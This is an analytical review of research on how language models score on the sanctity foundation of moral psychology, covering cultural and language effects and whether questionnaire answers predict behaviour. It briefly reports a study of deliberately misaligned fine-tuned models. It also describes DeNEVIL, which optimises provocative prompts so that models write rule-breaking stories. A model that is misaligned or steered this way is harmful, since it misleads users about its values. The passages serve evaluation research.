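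In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared 21 models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Americans who had rated the same 116 vignettes. Oliver and colleagues had no human sample. Kirgis asked most of the models to rate each vignette from 0 to 4 ten times, in separate queries. For some OpenAI and xAI models, he instead used token probabilities, multiplying each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and adding the results. He did not rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, so the score is slightly too low if other tokens have any probability.

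For each foundation, Kirgis subtracted the average human rating of each vignette from the model's rating and averaged the differences:

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ (model ratingᵢ − human ratingᵢ).

On average, the models judged violations of sanctity, authority and loyalty more leniently than Americans did, with the largest gap for loyalty, and judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly. They still ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did.

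*Do large language models rank moral values?* used forced choices covering seven kinds of violation, because Katelyn Wasson and colleagues split care into physical and emotional care and added liberty. They used six sets of vignettes, ranging from severe to mild. When they averaged all the choices, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked sanctity violations second worst, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast ranked them third. All four models ranked physical harm worst and sanctity violations worse than fairness violations. Llama 4's averaged choices did not form a consistent ranking.

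Sanctity's high rank is unstable. Its rank varied more than that of any other kind of violation, and it came both first and last in individual sets. In one of Grok's sets, swapping the order within each pair moved sanctity from second place to last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. The vignettes within a set also differed in severity, by up to about one point on a five-point scale that human raters scored, so sanctity's rank may partly reflect how severe the chosen vignettes were.

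This instability is compatible with Oliver and colleagues' study, where ratings of sanctity scenes were, on average, the most consistent from one repeat to the next. A model can rate every scene consistently and still rate some sanctity scenes far more harshly than others. Grok probably did, since its most common rating was 4 but its average was only 2.58. If so, sanctity's place in a ranking would depend heavily on which scenes the researcher picked.

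The table starts with the newest models. The scores come from different instruments and scales, so averaging them would be meaningless.

| Study | Instrument | Models | Repeats | Sanctity | Care | Human comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shao and colleagues | MFQ-30, 0–5 | 9, including GPT-5.4 | 5 per language | Below the midpoint | Above the midpoint | None for this questionnaire |
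| *Do large language models rank moral values?* | Choices between vignettes | 5, including GPT-5.2 | Token probabilities, both orders | Second or third worst of 7 in four models | Physical care first, emotional care fifth or sixth | Most people also put physical care first and loyalty last |
| Kirgis | 116 vignettes, 0–4 | 21, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10, or token probabilities | Below people | Above people | American sample |
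| Coppolillo and Ferrara | MFQ-2, 1–5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B | 5 | Not singled out as high | High | Correlations between scales only |
| Oliver and colleagues | 90 vignettes, 0–4 | 6, including Grok 3 | 5 | DeepSeek 2.92, Mistral 2.74, Grok 2.58, Gemini 2.36 | DeepSeek 3.13, GPT-4 2.52, Gemini 2.31 | None |
| Kundu and Goswami | 360 new questions, 0–5 | Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3, Mixtral 8x22B | Not reported | 3.300, 2.933, 3.683 | 3.033, 3.217, 3.567 | On 60 questions, 52 people averaged 2.6 on sanctity |

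The evidence that models score low on sanctity in absolute terms comes from the MFQ-30. Their scores on the vignettes and on Kundu and Goswami's questions are above the midpoint, although the midpoint of the vignette scale means "somewhat wrong", not neutral. Models often score lower on sanctity than on care, but there are exceptions on both the vignettes and Kundu and Goswami's questions. Kirgis found that models score lower on sanctity than people do, while Kundu and Goswami found that they score higher. It is reasonable to give Kirgis's result more weight because he tested more models and used an established instrument. However, his result applies to judgements of violations, and no comparable result exists for the newest models' questionnaire scores.

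### Do models answer like political liberals?

Kirgis describes his results as a liberal slant. Showing that a model scores higher on care than on sanctity is not enough to support this, because the Norwegians did too. The model has to put care further ahead of sanctity than people in general do:

D = (care − sanctity, for the model) − (care − sanctity, for people).

A positive D fits the liberal pattern. A general tendency to give high or low ratings cancels out in D. In Kirgis's data, D is positive on average because the models rated care violations more harshly than people did and sanctity violations less harshly. In Kundu and Goswami's data, D is negative for every model.

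| Respondent | Care | Sanctity | Care minus sanctity | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 people | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 | |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9 | 3.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3.3 | 3.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Results from outside the sanctity scale also support the liberal description. The models that Shao and colleagues tested mostly gave low ratings to social dominance and opposition to equality. Oliver and colleagues asked the chatbots to describe their own outlook at the end of each run. Coders classified 24 of the 30 descriptions of religion as secular humanist and 21 of the 30 descriptions of politics as progressive. These self-descriptions are weak evidence, because the prompt first told the chatbots that their answers had revealed coherent moral patterns. Despite the mostly progressive and secular self-descriptions, Grok and Mistral condemned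 many sanctity violations as strongly as the scale allowed.

A progressive might well condemn those acts too, perhaps because they seem harmful. Oliver and colleagues asked the chatbots for a one-sentence reason with every rating and used a classifier to sort the reasons by foundation. By one of their counts, the classifier put only 22% to 40% of the reasons for sanctity ratings in the sanctity category, depending on the chatbot, compared with 69% to 90% for care. That would fit Schein and Gray's view that people condemn such acts because they see harm in them. But the paper also reports 93% for sanctity without clearly explaining the difference, so the result needs checking.

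Coppolillo and Ferrara's results don't fit the liberal description well. Their three models scored high on loyalty and proportionality, strongly supported rewarding merit, and favoured social dominance. In people, those are mostly conservative answers. However, across the same models, support for social dominance correlated positively with care, the reverse of the human pattern. The scales may not measure the same thing in models as in people, in which case neither political label is justified.

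Kirgis also used principal component analysis to find out how models differ from one another. This treats each model as a point whose coordinates are its ratings, and looks for the direction in which the points are most spread out. If X is the table of ratings, with one row per model and the average of each column subtracted, the first component is

w₁ = the vector w of length 1 that maximizes Var(Xw).

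Kirgis interprets the first component mainly as variation in how harshly models judge disloyalty. The second component is the direction at right angles to w₁ with the most remaining spread. It is a trade-off between giving more weight to sanctity and giving more weight to fairness and liberty.

In Kirgis's analysis, sanctity and loyalty are most prominent on different components. This suggests that political leaning is not the main difference between models, since one would then expect a single component with care and fairness at one end and all three binding foundations at the other. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found sanctity set apart from the other foundations in the internal activations of 12 of 14 models. However, models that rated loyalty violations harshly also tended to rate authority and sanctity violations harshly, which supports the idea of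 a binding group. Care scores also correlated strongly with sanctity scores, which Kirgis suggests is because every company tries to prevent toxic output, whatever its other values.

In Kirgis's analysis, models from the same company lie close together, so the components may partly reflect differences between the six companies. He also found that each company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average. He describes this as a move towards care, fairness and liberty and away from "foundations like loyalty and authority", but he doesn't mention sanctity. Describing the models as liberal therefore seems more accurate for loyalty than for sanctity.

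### Training text, later training and religious wording

Oliver and colleagues suggest that models learn secular values from their training text because so much writing on the web is secular and Western. If they are right, a base model should already score low on sanctity, and a model trained on more non-Western text should score higher. DeepSeek's models, trained mostly on Chinese and English text, offer a rough test, and their results give this explanation little support. DeepSeek V3 had the highest average rating for sanctity violations that Oliver and colleagues report, but it rated everything harshly, and its care average was even higher. It also had the lowest sanctity score of the three models that Kundu and Goswami tested.

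Another possibility is that the gap between care and sanctity comes from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chatbot. Oliver and colleagues point out that the people who rate a model's answers at this stage often follow guidelines that stress avoiding harm and being fair. Kirgis thinks the similarity between models from the same company is consistent with this explanation. Companies probably train on much of the same web text but do their own post-training. But they also select and filter that text differently, and Kirgis does not claim to have identified the cause.

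One experiment shows that further training can change care scores much more than sanctity scores. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports MFQ-2 results for models of three sizes before and after training on trivia that made them misaligned. On a scale with positive and negative values, the average care score rose by 0.58, from −0.43 to 0.15, while the average sanctity score fell by 0.13, from 0.09 to −0.04. In the largest model, sanctity changed by 0.46 and care by 0.75. If ordinary post-training also changes mainly care, it could leave sanctity low relative to care without changing sanctity much. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because training that makes a model misaligned differs from ordinary post-training.

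The best way to separate the two explanations would be to test the same model before and after post-training. If the base model already scored low on sanctity, the pretraining text would be the more likely cause. The test would have to use token probabilities, because base models often do not answer questionnaire items. Kundu and Goswami planned to compare base and instruction-tuned models but could not afford it.

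The wording of the items could also lower the score. A model that rates the MFQ-30 item about God's approval 0 and averages 2.5, the midpoint, on the other five sanctity items scores 12.5 / 6 = 2.08, so that one item is enough to put it below the midpoint. This could explain some of what Shao and colleagues found, and they have released the raw answers, so other researchers can check each item. The vignettes do not ask about God's approval, and the models scored above the midpoint on them, as this explanation predicts. But Kirgis's models also rated the sanctity vignettes less harshly than people did, and the item about God cannot explain that.

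Religion can affect a persona's sanctity score even when the questionnaire does not mention God. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on the MFQ-2, personas for whom religion was "not at all important" averaged 2.55 on sanctity, while those for whom it was "quite important" averaged 4.09. The share scoring 4 or higher rose from 2% to 71%. In Atari and colleagues' data, people with no religion averaged 2.45, close to the average for the least religious personas.

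A model that answers like a secular person by default will therefore probably score low on the MFQ-2 too, even though that questionnaire has no item about God. The secular self-descriptions that Oliver and colleagues collected suggest that many models do answer this way. It is still unknown whether they learned this from their training text or in post-training.

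## Does the score change with the language or the country in the prompt?

A researcher can test how a model handles Egypt in two ways. She can give it a questionnaire in Arabic and ask for its own answers, or she can ask it, in any language, how an average Egyptian would answer. The second question has a roughly correct answer, which is what Egyptians said when psychologists asked them. There is no correct answer to the first, because a model answering in Arabic need not give the same opinions as Arabic speakers.

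Sanctity is a hard test in both experiments because people in different countries disagree about it so much. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes data from 25 populations, which endorsed care, equality and proportionality to fairly similar degrees but differed most on the binding foundations of authority, loyalty and sanctity. A model that gave every country the same profile would therefore make its largest errors on those three.

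### The model's own answers in another language

Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in Arabic, Farsi, English, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese, French and Russian. GPT-4o-mini averaged 3.21 on sanctity in the languages of WEIRD societies and 3.47 in the others, according to the paper's appendix. A summary table in the same paper mistakenly swaps these two figures.

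The difference between groups of languages in the appendix is in the same direction as in people, but it is only 0.26 points. Egyptians and the Irish differ by 1.68 points on the same scale. Khan and colleagues often moved models' answers by the equivalent of more than 0.46 points just by changing the format of a question, so the difference could easily come from the procedure. Aksoy also had human scores for only six of the eight languages.

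Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested GPT-4o-mini in many more languages. They used questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study rather than a moral foundations questionnaire. These surveys ask people in many countries how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). People often condemn some of these acts, such as casual sex, prostitution and suicide, on grounds of sanctity.

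For each country, they put the questions to the model in every language that the survey had used there, ten times per question. They then combined the languages into one score per country:

country score = Σₗ wₗ × mₗ.

Here *mₗ* is the model's average answer in language *l*, and *wₗ* is the share of the country's respondents who answered in that language. If 70% of people answered in a language where the model averages 4, and 30% in one where it averages 6, the country scores 4.6.

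To measure how far apart two countries are, *a* and *b*, they took the root mean squared difference over the *k* questions:

d(a, b) = √[ (1/k) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² ].

They calculated these distances once from people's answers and once from the model's, and compared the two sets.

The model's answers varied substantially with the language, but this did not bring them close to the views of the people who speak it. Agreement was highest for English-speaking and Western European countries. WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while countries within each group were mostly slightly farther apart. Countries that share a language were an exception because of the method. The model has one set of answers in Spanish, so two countries surveyed only in Spanish get the same score however much their people disagree.

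The pattern also depended on the subject. The model condemned tax cheating, bribes and fare dodging in nearly every language, and more strongly than people do. Its answers on political violence varied more from country to country than people's did. The questions closest to sanctity were in a group about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. The model's answers to this group varied much less than people's and stayed within the range typical of WEIRD countries.

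The direction of the model's error on these acts outside the WEIRD countries is unclear. Vicario and colleagues write that the model was more restrictive than the local population. That is hard to reconcile with answers in the WEIRD range, since people in WEIRD countries are generally more permissive about sex and divorce. They also interpret negative deviations as "more restrictive" for this group of questions but as more accepting for the group that includes suicide and prostitution. The finding that the model's answers vary too little is safer than any claim about direction, because it does not depend on the sign.

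### Culture or translation?

When a model gives different answers in Arabic and English, it may have picked up different moral outlooks from the texts in each language, or it may be responding to a translation that makes a statement stronger or weaker. "Chastity is an important virtue" is easier to accept if the word for chastity suggests modesty than if it suggests never having had sex. Translation can also affect the labels on the scale, because "describes me extremely well" can be a bolder claim in one language than in another.

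*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) argues, from collections of texts labelled for moral foundations, that machine translation preserves moral meaning. This helps a researcher who only needs to know whether a text is about sanctity. It is less useful for ratings, because a translated item can still be about chastity but draw answers half a point higher than the original.

Translation affects people's answers too. If a strongly worded Arabic item lowers the ratings of both Egyptians and the model, the model will seem to have adapted to Egyptian culture when it has only responded to the same wording. Researchers could check this by translating the Arabic items literally back into English and giving the model that version. If its English answers now resemble its Arabic ones, the wording explains the difference; otherwise, the language itself probably matters.

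*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tested models on 24 moral scenes in nine languages. In 15 scenes, the right thing to do might depend on how well a country's institutions work, and in the nine control scenes it should not. If models had absorbed the experience of each language's speakers, their answers should have differed more between languages on the 15 institutional scenes than on the controls, but they differed about equally on both. This shows that answers can vary between languages for reasons unconnected with how the speakers live, although the study does not address sanctity directly and, with so few scenes, could have missed a small effect.

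### Predicting how people in a country would answer

The largest experiment of the other kind is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Two of its four authors, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, helped develop the theory and the MFQ-2. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The researchers had survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, weighted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate the same statements, ten times per statement. They collected 103,680 answers, which fits six model versions and 36 statements (48 × 36 × 10 × 6). They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

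For each country, they measured the overall error as the Euclidean distance between the predicted and actual scores on the six foundations:

distance = √[ Σ_f (predicted_f − actual_f)² ].

The models underestimated sanctity in most countries, especially less Western ones. They also underestimated equality, and they overestimated care, most clearly in Western countries. Across all the foundations combined, they overestimated moral concern in the United States, Canada and Australia and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

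Dolan reports that the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in those languages too. The models still underestimated the moral values of people outside the West, so English prompts do not explain the underestimates.

A model could produce the sanctity result through two simpler errors combined, pulling every country towards the average and placing all countries too low. The table applies invented errors of both kinds to the real MFQ-2 averages for three countries. The "Compressed" column halves each country's distance from 3.35, the midpoint between Egypt and Ireland. The next column also subtracts 0.30.

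| Country | People's sanctity score | Compressed | Compressed and lowered | Final error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt | 4.19 | 3.77 | 3.47 | −0.72 |
| Belgium | 3.01 | 3.18 | 2.88 | −0.13 |
| Ireland | 2.51 | 2.93 | 2.63 | +0.12 |

If a model's only error were making countries too similar, it would overestimate sanctity in Belgium and Ireland. The real models underestimated it in most countries, so they probably also place sanctity too low in general. Adding 0.30 to every score would not fully correct the predictions, because Egypt would still be 0.42 too low and Ireland would be 0.42 too high.

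The survey respondents took part online, so they may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. If that also makes them less traditional, the models' real error on sanctity is larger than the researchers measured.

The researchers questioned the OpenAI models in 2024, and all of them have since been replaced. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي يهتم بالحقوق الفردية في الغرب*, an Arabic account of their study, Zewail and Figueroa say it is still unclear whether newer models, or models trained in languages other than English, show the same pattern.

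### Country names and fuller personas

Simon Münker's *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* is also an experiment of this second kind, although it asks the models for role-play rather than an estimate. Münker gave six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families personas that specified little more than a geographical origin. The models filled in the MFQ-2 repeatedly for each of 19 origins, and he compared the results with human data from the same places.

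People's scores on authority, loyalty and sanctity differed widely between countries. Llama 3.1 8B gave much more similar answers across countries. Mistral 7B's averages varied more, but as a group they were shifted away from the human scores. These are the same two errors as in the table. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) also found that models tend to show smaller differences between countries than surveys do.

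Münker concludes that the models homogenize moral diversity, but this is too broad for his own results. He used analysis of variance to test, for each of the 36 items, whether the persona changed the answers. The test compares two kinds of variation:

F = variation between personas / variation between runs with the same persona.

With Mistral 7B, the persona made a significant difference on only two items, about what chance would produce in 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold. The model's averages could still vary between countries, because when answers vary a lot from run to run, only large differences between personas reach significance. The persona made a significant difference on 21 items with Llama 3.1 8B and on 34 with Qwen 2.5 7B. The Qwen model also came closest to the human data overall, closer than the version ten times its size. Some models therefore respond to a country's name,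 and larger models do not always match the human data better.

Describing a persona's culture in more detail seems to produce clearer cultural differences in the scores. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* builds its personas from ten cultural variables instead of a country's name. In three open models, including the fairly recent Qwen3.5-9B, scores on loyalty, authority and sanctity varied with the persona's culture, while scores on the individualizing foundations stayed fairly constant. People show roughly the same pattern. The predictions may still be inaccurate, since a model could, for example, exaggerate the effect of religion and produce a plausible pattern anyway.

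### Japan

All the models Münker tested matched the human data poorly for Japan, with an average distance of 2.970. He calls this figure a mean absolute difference, but it can't be an average gap in points on the questionnaire's 1-to-5 scale, because the largest distance he reports for Japan is 4.335 and two ratings on that scale differ by at most 4. The figures are still usable for ranking countries, and Japan ranks worst.

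Münker takes this as a sign that East Asian morality is hard for models to represent. It could also come from the low ratings Japanese respondents gave on every foundation. One hypothetical model might predict all six foundations 0.9 points too high, while another gets four exactly right but predicts care 0.7 points too high and sanctity 0.7 points too low.

| | Care | Sanctity | Care minus sanctity | Euclidean distance from people |
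| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese respondents | 3.03 | 2.63 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Model A, everything 0.9 too high | 3.93 | 3.53 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Model B, care and sanctity wrong | 3.73 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 0.99 |

Model A's distance is more than twice model B's, yet it reproduces the priorities of the Japanese exactly. Its ratings are too high only because the Japanese avoid high ratings. Model B's ratings wrongly suggest that they care a great deal about harm and hardly at all about sanctity. Model B is the better choice for a polling company that needs the raw ratings, while model A is better for someone who wants to know what Japanese people find important.

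The same problem affects the claim that models underestimate how much Nigerians or Moroccans care about morality. If people in some countries agree more readily with any statement, they will look more concerned about everything. A model that doesn't account for this habit gets their survey answers wrong, but not necessarily their values. Dolan reports that the researchers found the same pattern with another theory of morality and data from 63 countries, but a habit of agreeing could affect those answers too.

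The result for sanctity is harder to attribute to a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Such a tendency would push care and sanctity in the same direction, but *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* found that the models overestimated care and underestimated sanctity. Comparing predicted and actual answers to the same items within one country does not require measurement invariance, but concluding that a model misjudges Egyptians' values more than Irish people's does.

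### Is a uniform profile a fault?

Vicario and colleagues set out two ways to interpret a model that gives the same answers in every language. When a question has a correct answer that anyone can check, users want consistency, and a model that does arithmetic better in English than in Farsi has a defect. Moral judgements depend more on culture, so one might expect a model working in Farsi to draw on the outlook of people who write in Farsi.

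There is a good case for a model giving consistent answers across languages, even on moral questions. An Egyptian woman might ask a chatbot in Arabic whether it is wrong to live with her boyfriend before marriage, then ask again in English and get a more lenient answer. She would have reason to find this arbitrary, since only the language changed. Many Egyptians also score much lower on sanctity than their country's high average. A model that adopted that average whenever someone wrote in Arabic would treat them, and Arabic speakers in Paris, as typical Egyptians.

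The case for a consistent profile is weaker if that profile reflects the morality of one group of users. An English speaker who gets secular answers in every language may never notice, while a devout Egyptian would get answers in her own language that reflect someone else's morality. A company can defend choosing such a profile, but not on the grounds that it is neutral.

When a model predicts what people think, consistency across languages and countries does not excuse a wrong answer. If the same woman asks how her neighbours will react, she needs to know what they think, whatever the model's own view. An answer that underestimates their concern with chastity could seriously harm her. Zewail and Figueroa mention moderating online content, writing public-health messages and translating a poem as other tasks that require a model to know what people hold sacred. A model could do all of these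 well and still give everyone the same answer about its own views.

### Whose sanctity does a model represent?

The models' own views are towards the secular end of Western opinion rather than at its average. According to Jurnalul's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică clară*, *The Economist* gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey, and nearly all of them fell in the secular and progressive part of the map that researchers use to compare countries. Some were further in that direction than Sweden. Kirgis's models also rated sanctity violations less harshly than Americans did.

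The exception among the 25 was Talkie, a model trained only on texts published before 1931. Its answers were considerably more conservative, although still less traditional than the prevailing values in parts of Latin America and Africa. This suggests that the training text strongly influences a model's values. Atari told Dolan that the distortions probably come both from cultural biases in the data and from the later training companies use to make models acceptable as chatbots. The people who rate a model's answers during that later training are often Western.

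The nationality of the company that developed the model seems to matter less. *Faithful or evasive?* reviews earlier work and says that Chinese and American models do not divide neatly by country, and that alignment method explains more of how they cluster. Jurnalul reports that many Chinese models avoid subjects that are sensitive in Beijing but give fairly progressive answers on same-sex marriage.

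More text in other languages might not solve the problem, because the people who publish in a language are not a random sample of those who speak it. A model that had learned everything in its Arabic training text might still misjudge what an average Egyptian thinks about chastity. Jurnalul also cites a study in *Nature* in which models' answers were closer to the government's position in countries with little press freedom. Atari thinks models may estimate moral values more accurately where the press is freer, as in the Netherlands and Sweden.

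## Do questionnaire answers predict what a model judges and writes?

People's scores on the MFQ-30 predict how they judge particular acts. In Clifford and colleagues' American data, people who gave a foundation more weight on the questionnaire also rated violations of it in the vignettes as more wrong. The questionnaire scores explained 17% to 38% of the variance in the ratings, depending on the kind of violation. A language model's sanctity score would be more useful if it also predicted which acts the model condemns, what advice it gives and what it writes in a story.

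### General statements and particular acts

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, tried to repeat the American result with four models. They call a model hypocritical if it endorses a value in general but does not apply it to particular cases, though they doubt that deception is involved. In each run, a model answered the MFQ-30 and 68 of the vignettes in one conversation. Each model did 100 runs with the questionnaire first and 100 with the vignettes first. Llama 2's answers exceeded its length limit, and only three of Gemini Pro's outputs were usable. That left 189 valid runs from GPT-4 and 158 from Claude 2.1, both now very old models.

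GPT-4 was about as consistent within each instrument as people are. Its average alpha was 0.81 on the questionnaire (0.74 for people) and 0.72 on the vignettes (0.87 for people). Claude's was only 0.46 on the questionnaire but 0.91 on the vignettes.

Nunes and colleagues then used the five questionnaire scores to predict the average rating for each of seven kinds of vignette. The seven kinds were liberty and the five foundations, with physical and emotional care counted separately.

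rating = b₀ + b₁ care + b₂ fairness + b₃ loyalty + b₄ authority + b₅ sanctity + error

If a model applies its stated concern with sanctity to cases, b₅ should be clearly positive for the sanctity vignettes and smaller for the others. For GPT-4, b₅ was 0.04 for the sanctity vignettes, and it was not significantly different from zero for any kind of vignette. Two of GPT-4's 35 coefficients were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce (35 × 0.05 = 1.75).

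Claude's sanctity score significantly predicted all seven kinds of rating, with a coefficient of 0.26 for sanctity vignettes and 0.42 for loyalty vignettes. The sanctity result is an exception to Nunes and colleagues' statement that the significant predictors did not correspond to the foundation being judged. But a score that predicts harsher ratings of everything is poor evidence of a concern with sanctity in particular, since Claude may have been stricter in some runs than in others. Each model's five scores together explained only 7.4% of the variance in sanctity ratings for Claude and 3.6% for GPT-4.

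Nunes and colleagues suggest that the models have learned which answers go together in texts about the questionnaire, and separately which go together in texts about the vignettes, without the concept that connects the two. That is possible, but their design has a weakness that could produce the same result. They treated each run of a model as if it were a different person. Suppose that both instruments measure a respondent's level of concern with sanctity, each with some independent noise. The correlation between them is then

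r = S / (S + N),

where S is the variance in the level between respondents and N is the variance of the noise in each instrument. In people, S and N might both be 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.5. If all the runs come from one model with a settled level of concern, S is zero and so is the correlation, even if the model applies that concern perfectly.

Work by Abdurahman and colleagues (2024) points to the same difficulty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* summarizes it as finding "limited variance and weak nomological structure" in models. Nomological structure is the pattern of relationships that a theory predicts between constructs, such as that people who care more about sanctity are also more religious. Low variance can itself weaken these relationships. If S in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while the noise stays the same, the correlation drops from 0.5 to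 0.09.

The result from Nunes and colleagues is still informative because each model had its earlier answers in context when it completed the second instrument. A model that had just rated sanctity low could have judged the sanctity scenes leniently to match. GPT-4 did not measurably adjust its answers to match its earlier ones, whichever instrument came first. So its stated values did not guide its later judgements within a conversation, but its average answers on the two instruments might still have agreed.

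### From one model to another

Researchers can avoid this problem by treating each model as a single respondent and comparing many models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz et al., 2025) did this with 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been replaced but is much newer than GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model filled in the MFQ-30 and gave advice on realistic dilemmas. The sanctity dilemmas came from Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o then judged whether the advice favoured the action that affirmed the value in question.

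They ranked the models by questionnaire score and again by advice, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. If the questionnaire predicted the advice perfectly, every *d* would be zero and ρ would be 1. For sanctity, the correlation was at best weakly positive. Jung and colleagues also tested questionnaires on racism and sexism, and found that models with lower scores sometimes behaved worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, for instance, but its reference letters for women were full of words about warmth.

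Unreliable answers do not fully explain this. Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed the answers of 150 Americans, although reversing the order of the options had a much larger effect. Scores on the different questionnaires were also correlated roughly as they are in people. Models that scored higher on authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need protection (ρ = 0.43), and models that scored higher on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (ρ = −0.37). Jung and colleagues suspect that a direct question about a sensitive topic triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

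The evidence on sanctity is weaker than it looks, because the study excluded one model that did not follow the instructions for the advice task. With 16 models, an observed correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.63. Several of the models also belong to the same families, so there are fewer independent comparisons. The results make a very close relationship unlikely, but the study could have missed a moderate one. It also used only one kind of task for each foundation.

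*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared moral values with models' judgements of dilemmas in several languages and found that the relationship between them varied by language. This makes it less likely that one general rule can predict a model's behaviour from its questionnaire score.

### MoralPrompt and the violation rate

Asking a model for advice is still close to asking it directly about right and wrong. In *DENEVIL*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2023) studied what models write when nobody asks for a moral opinion. They argue that questionnaires test whether a model knows the approved answer, and that a model can know it without following it. Their alternative is MoralPrompt, the set of 2,397 provocative story openings that Bai and colleagues later used.

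Duan and colleagues began with 522 short moral rules, such as a rule against swearing at someone, and assigned each to one foundation. For each rule, ChatGPT listed everyday situations in which people might break it and wrote a short story about each situation. ChatGPT then cut each story just before the violation, and the researchers kept the first part as an opening. Sanctity has 109 of the rules and 506 of the openings.

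A search procedure, also called DeNEVIL, then made the openings more provocative. It had the model write several continuations that broke the rule, and then looked for new openings that would make those continuations likely. Each candidate opening *x* received the score

S(x) = Σₖ wₖ [log p(¬v | yₖ, x) + log p(yₖ | x)],

where *yₖ* is one of the continuations, *wₖ* is the weight given to it, and *¬v* means that it breaks the rule. The first term favours continuations that clearly break the rule, and the second favours openings from which they follow naturally. After up to three rounds, the result is a plausible everyday scene that stops when a character is about to do something wrong.

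To test a model, Duan and colleagues had it write ten completions of up to 100 tokens for each opening, or 23,970 in all. A classifier received each completion together with the rule and decided whether the completion broke it. The violation rate is

violation rate = completions judged to break the rule / all completions.

Duan and colleagues tested 27 models released up to July 2023. ChatGPT did best, but its violation rate was still 70% on the 1,965 openings set aside for a later experiment. They also tested four models on the MFQ-30 and on questions about whether an act is acceptable. These models did best on the questions about acts and worst on MoralPrompt. Duan and colleagues conclude that the models had learned about the values but had not really adopted them.

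That conclusion is too strong. The search procedure selected story openings that tended to produce violations, so a high violation rate is partly a result of the test's design. Human writers who finished the same stories might also have a high rate, since a scene that builds up to a wrongful act usually goes on to include it. Writing about a violation, such as the desecration of a grave, also doesn't imply approving of it.

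The violation rate also depends on how well a model tells stories, so a weaker writer can get a better score. GPT-4 had a higher rate than ChatGPT, and Duan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's more elaborate plots may have contained more wrongdoing. Chinese models such as Baichuan had relatively low rates, perhaps because their weaker English made them less likely to continue the openings as intended.

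The questionnaire half of the comparison also has a problem, because it treats agreement with a value as a sign of understanding it. Duan and colleagues took ChatGPT's agreement that men and women have different roles in society as a sign that it had learned human values well, but many people would disagree with that item on moral grounds. Similarly, a model that gives chastity a low rating may be rejecting the value rather than failing to understand it.

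Comparisons between models on the same openings are more persuasive, because the provocation is the same for each model. Llama 2 scored much higher on the questionnaire after chat training, but models in the same series had similar violation rates with or without it. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 had a rate of 77.7%, while the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which had no chat training, had 76.9%. Chat training seems to have improved the questionnaire answers far more than the stories. Part of the improvement may only reflect an ability to follow the questionnaire's instructions, which base models often lack.

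### Errors by the MoralPrompt classifier

The violation rate can only be as good as the classifier behind it. Duan and colleagues trained theirs on 14,483 examples, and it was right about 90% of the time on similar texts. On texts by GPT-4, which had supplied none of the training examples, its accuracy fell to 81%. If it makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the observed rate is

observed rate = 0.81 × true rate + 0.19 × (1 − true rate).

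A true rate of 70% would then appear as 62%, and a true rate of 5% as 22%. A difference of 20 points between two models would shrink to about 12. The order of the models would stay the same if the classifier had the same error rates for each model, but the error rates might differ because some models write more like the classifier's training examples than others.

### How well can a program recognize sanctity in text?

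The MoralPrompt classifier's task is relatively easy because the rule the text might break is already known. To measure how often a model brings up sanctity unprompted, researchers need a classifier that can recognize the foundation itself. They can train a small specialized classifier on human-labelled texts or use a general language model.

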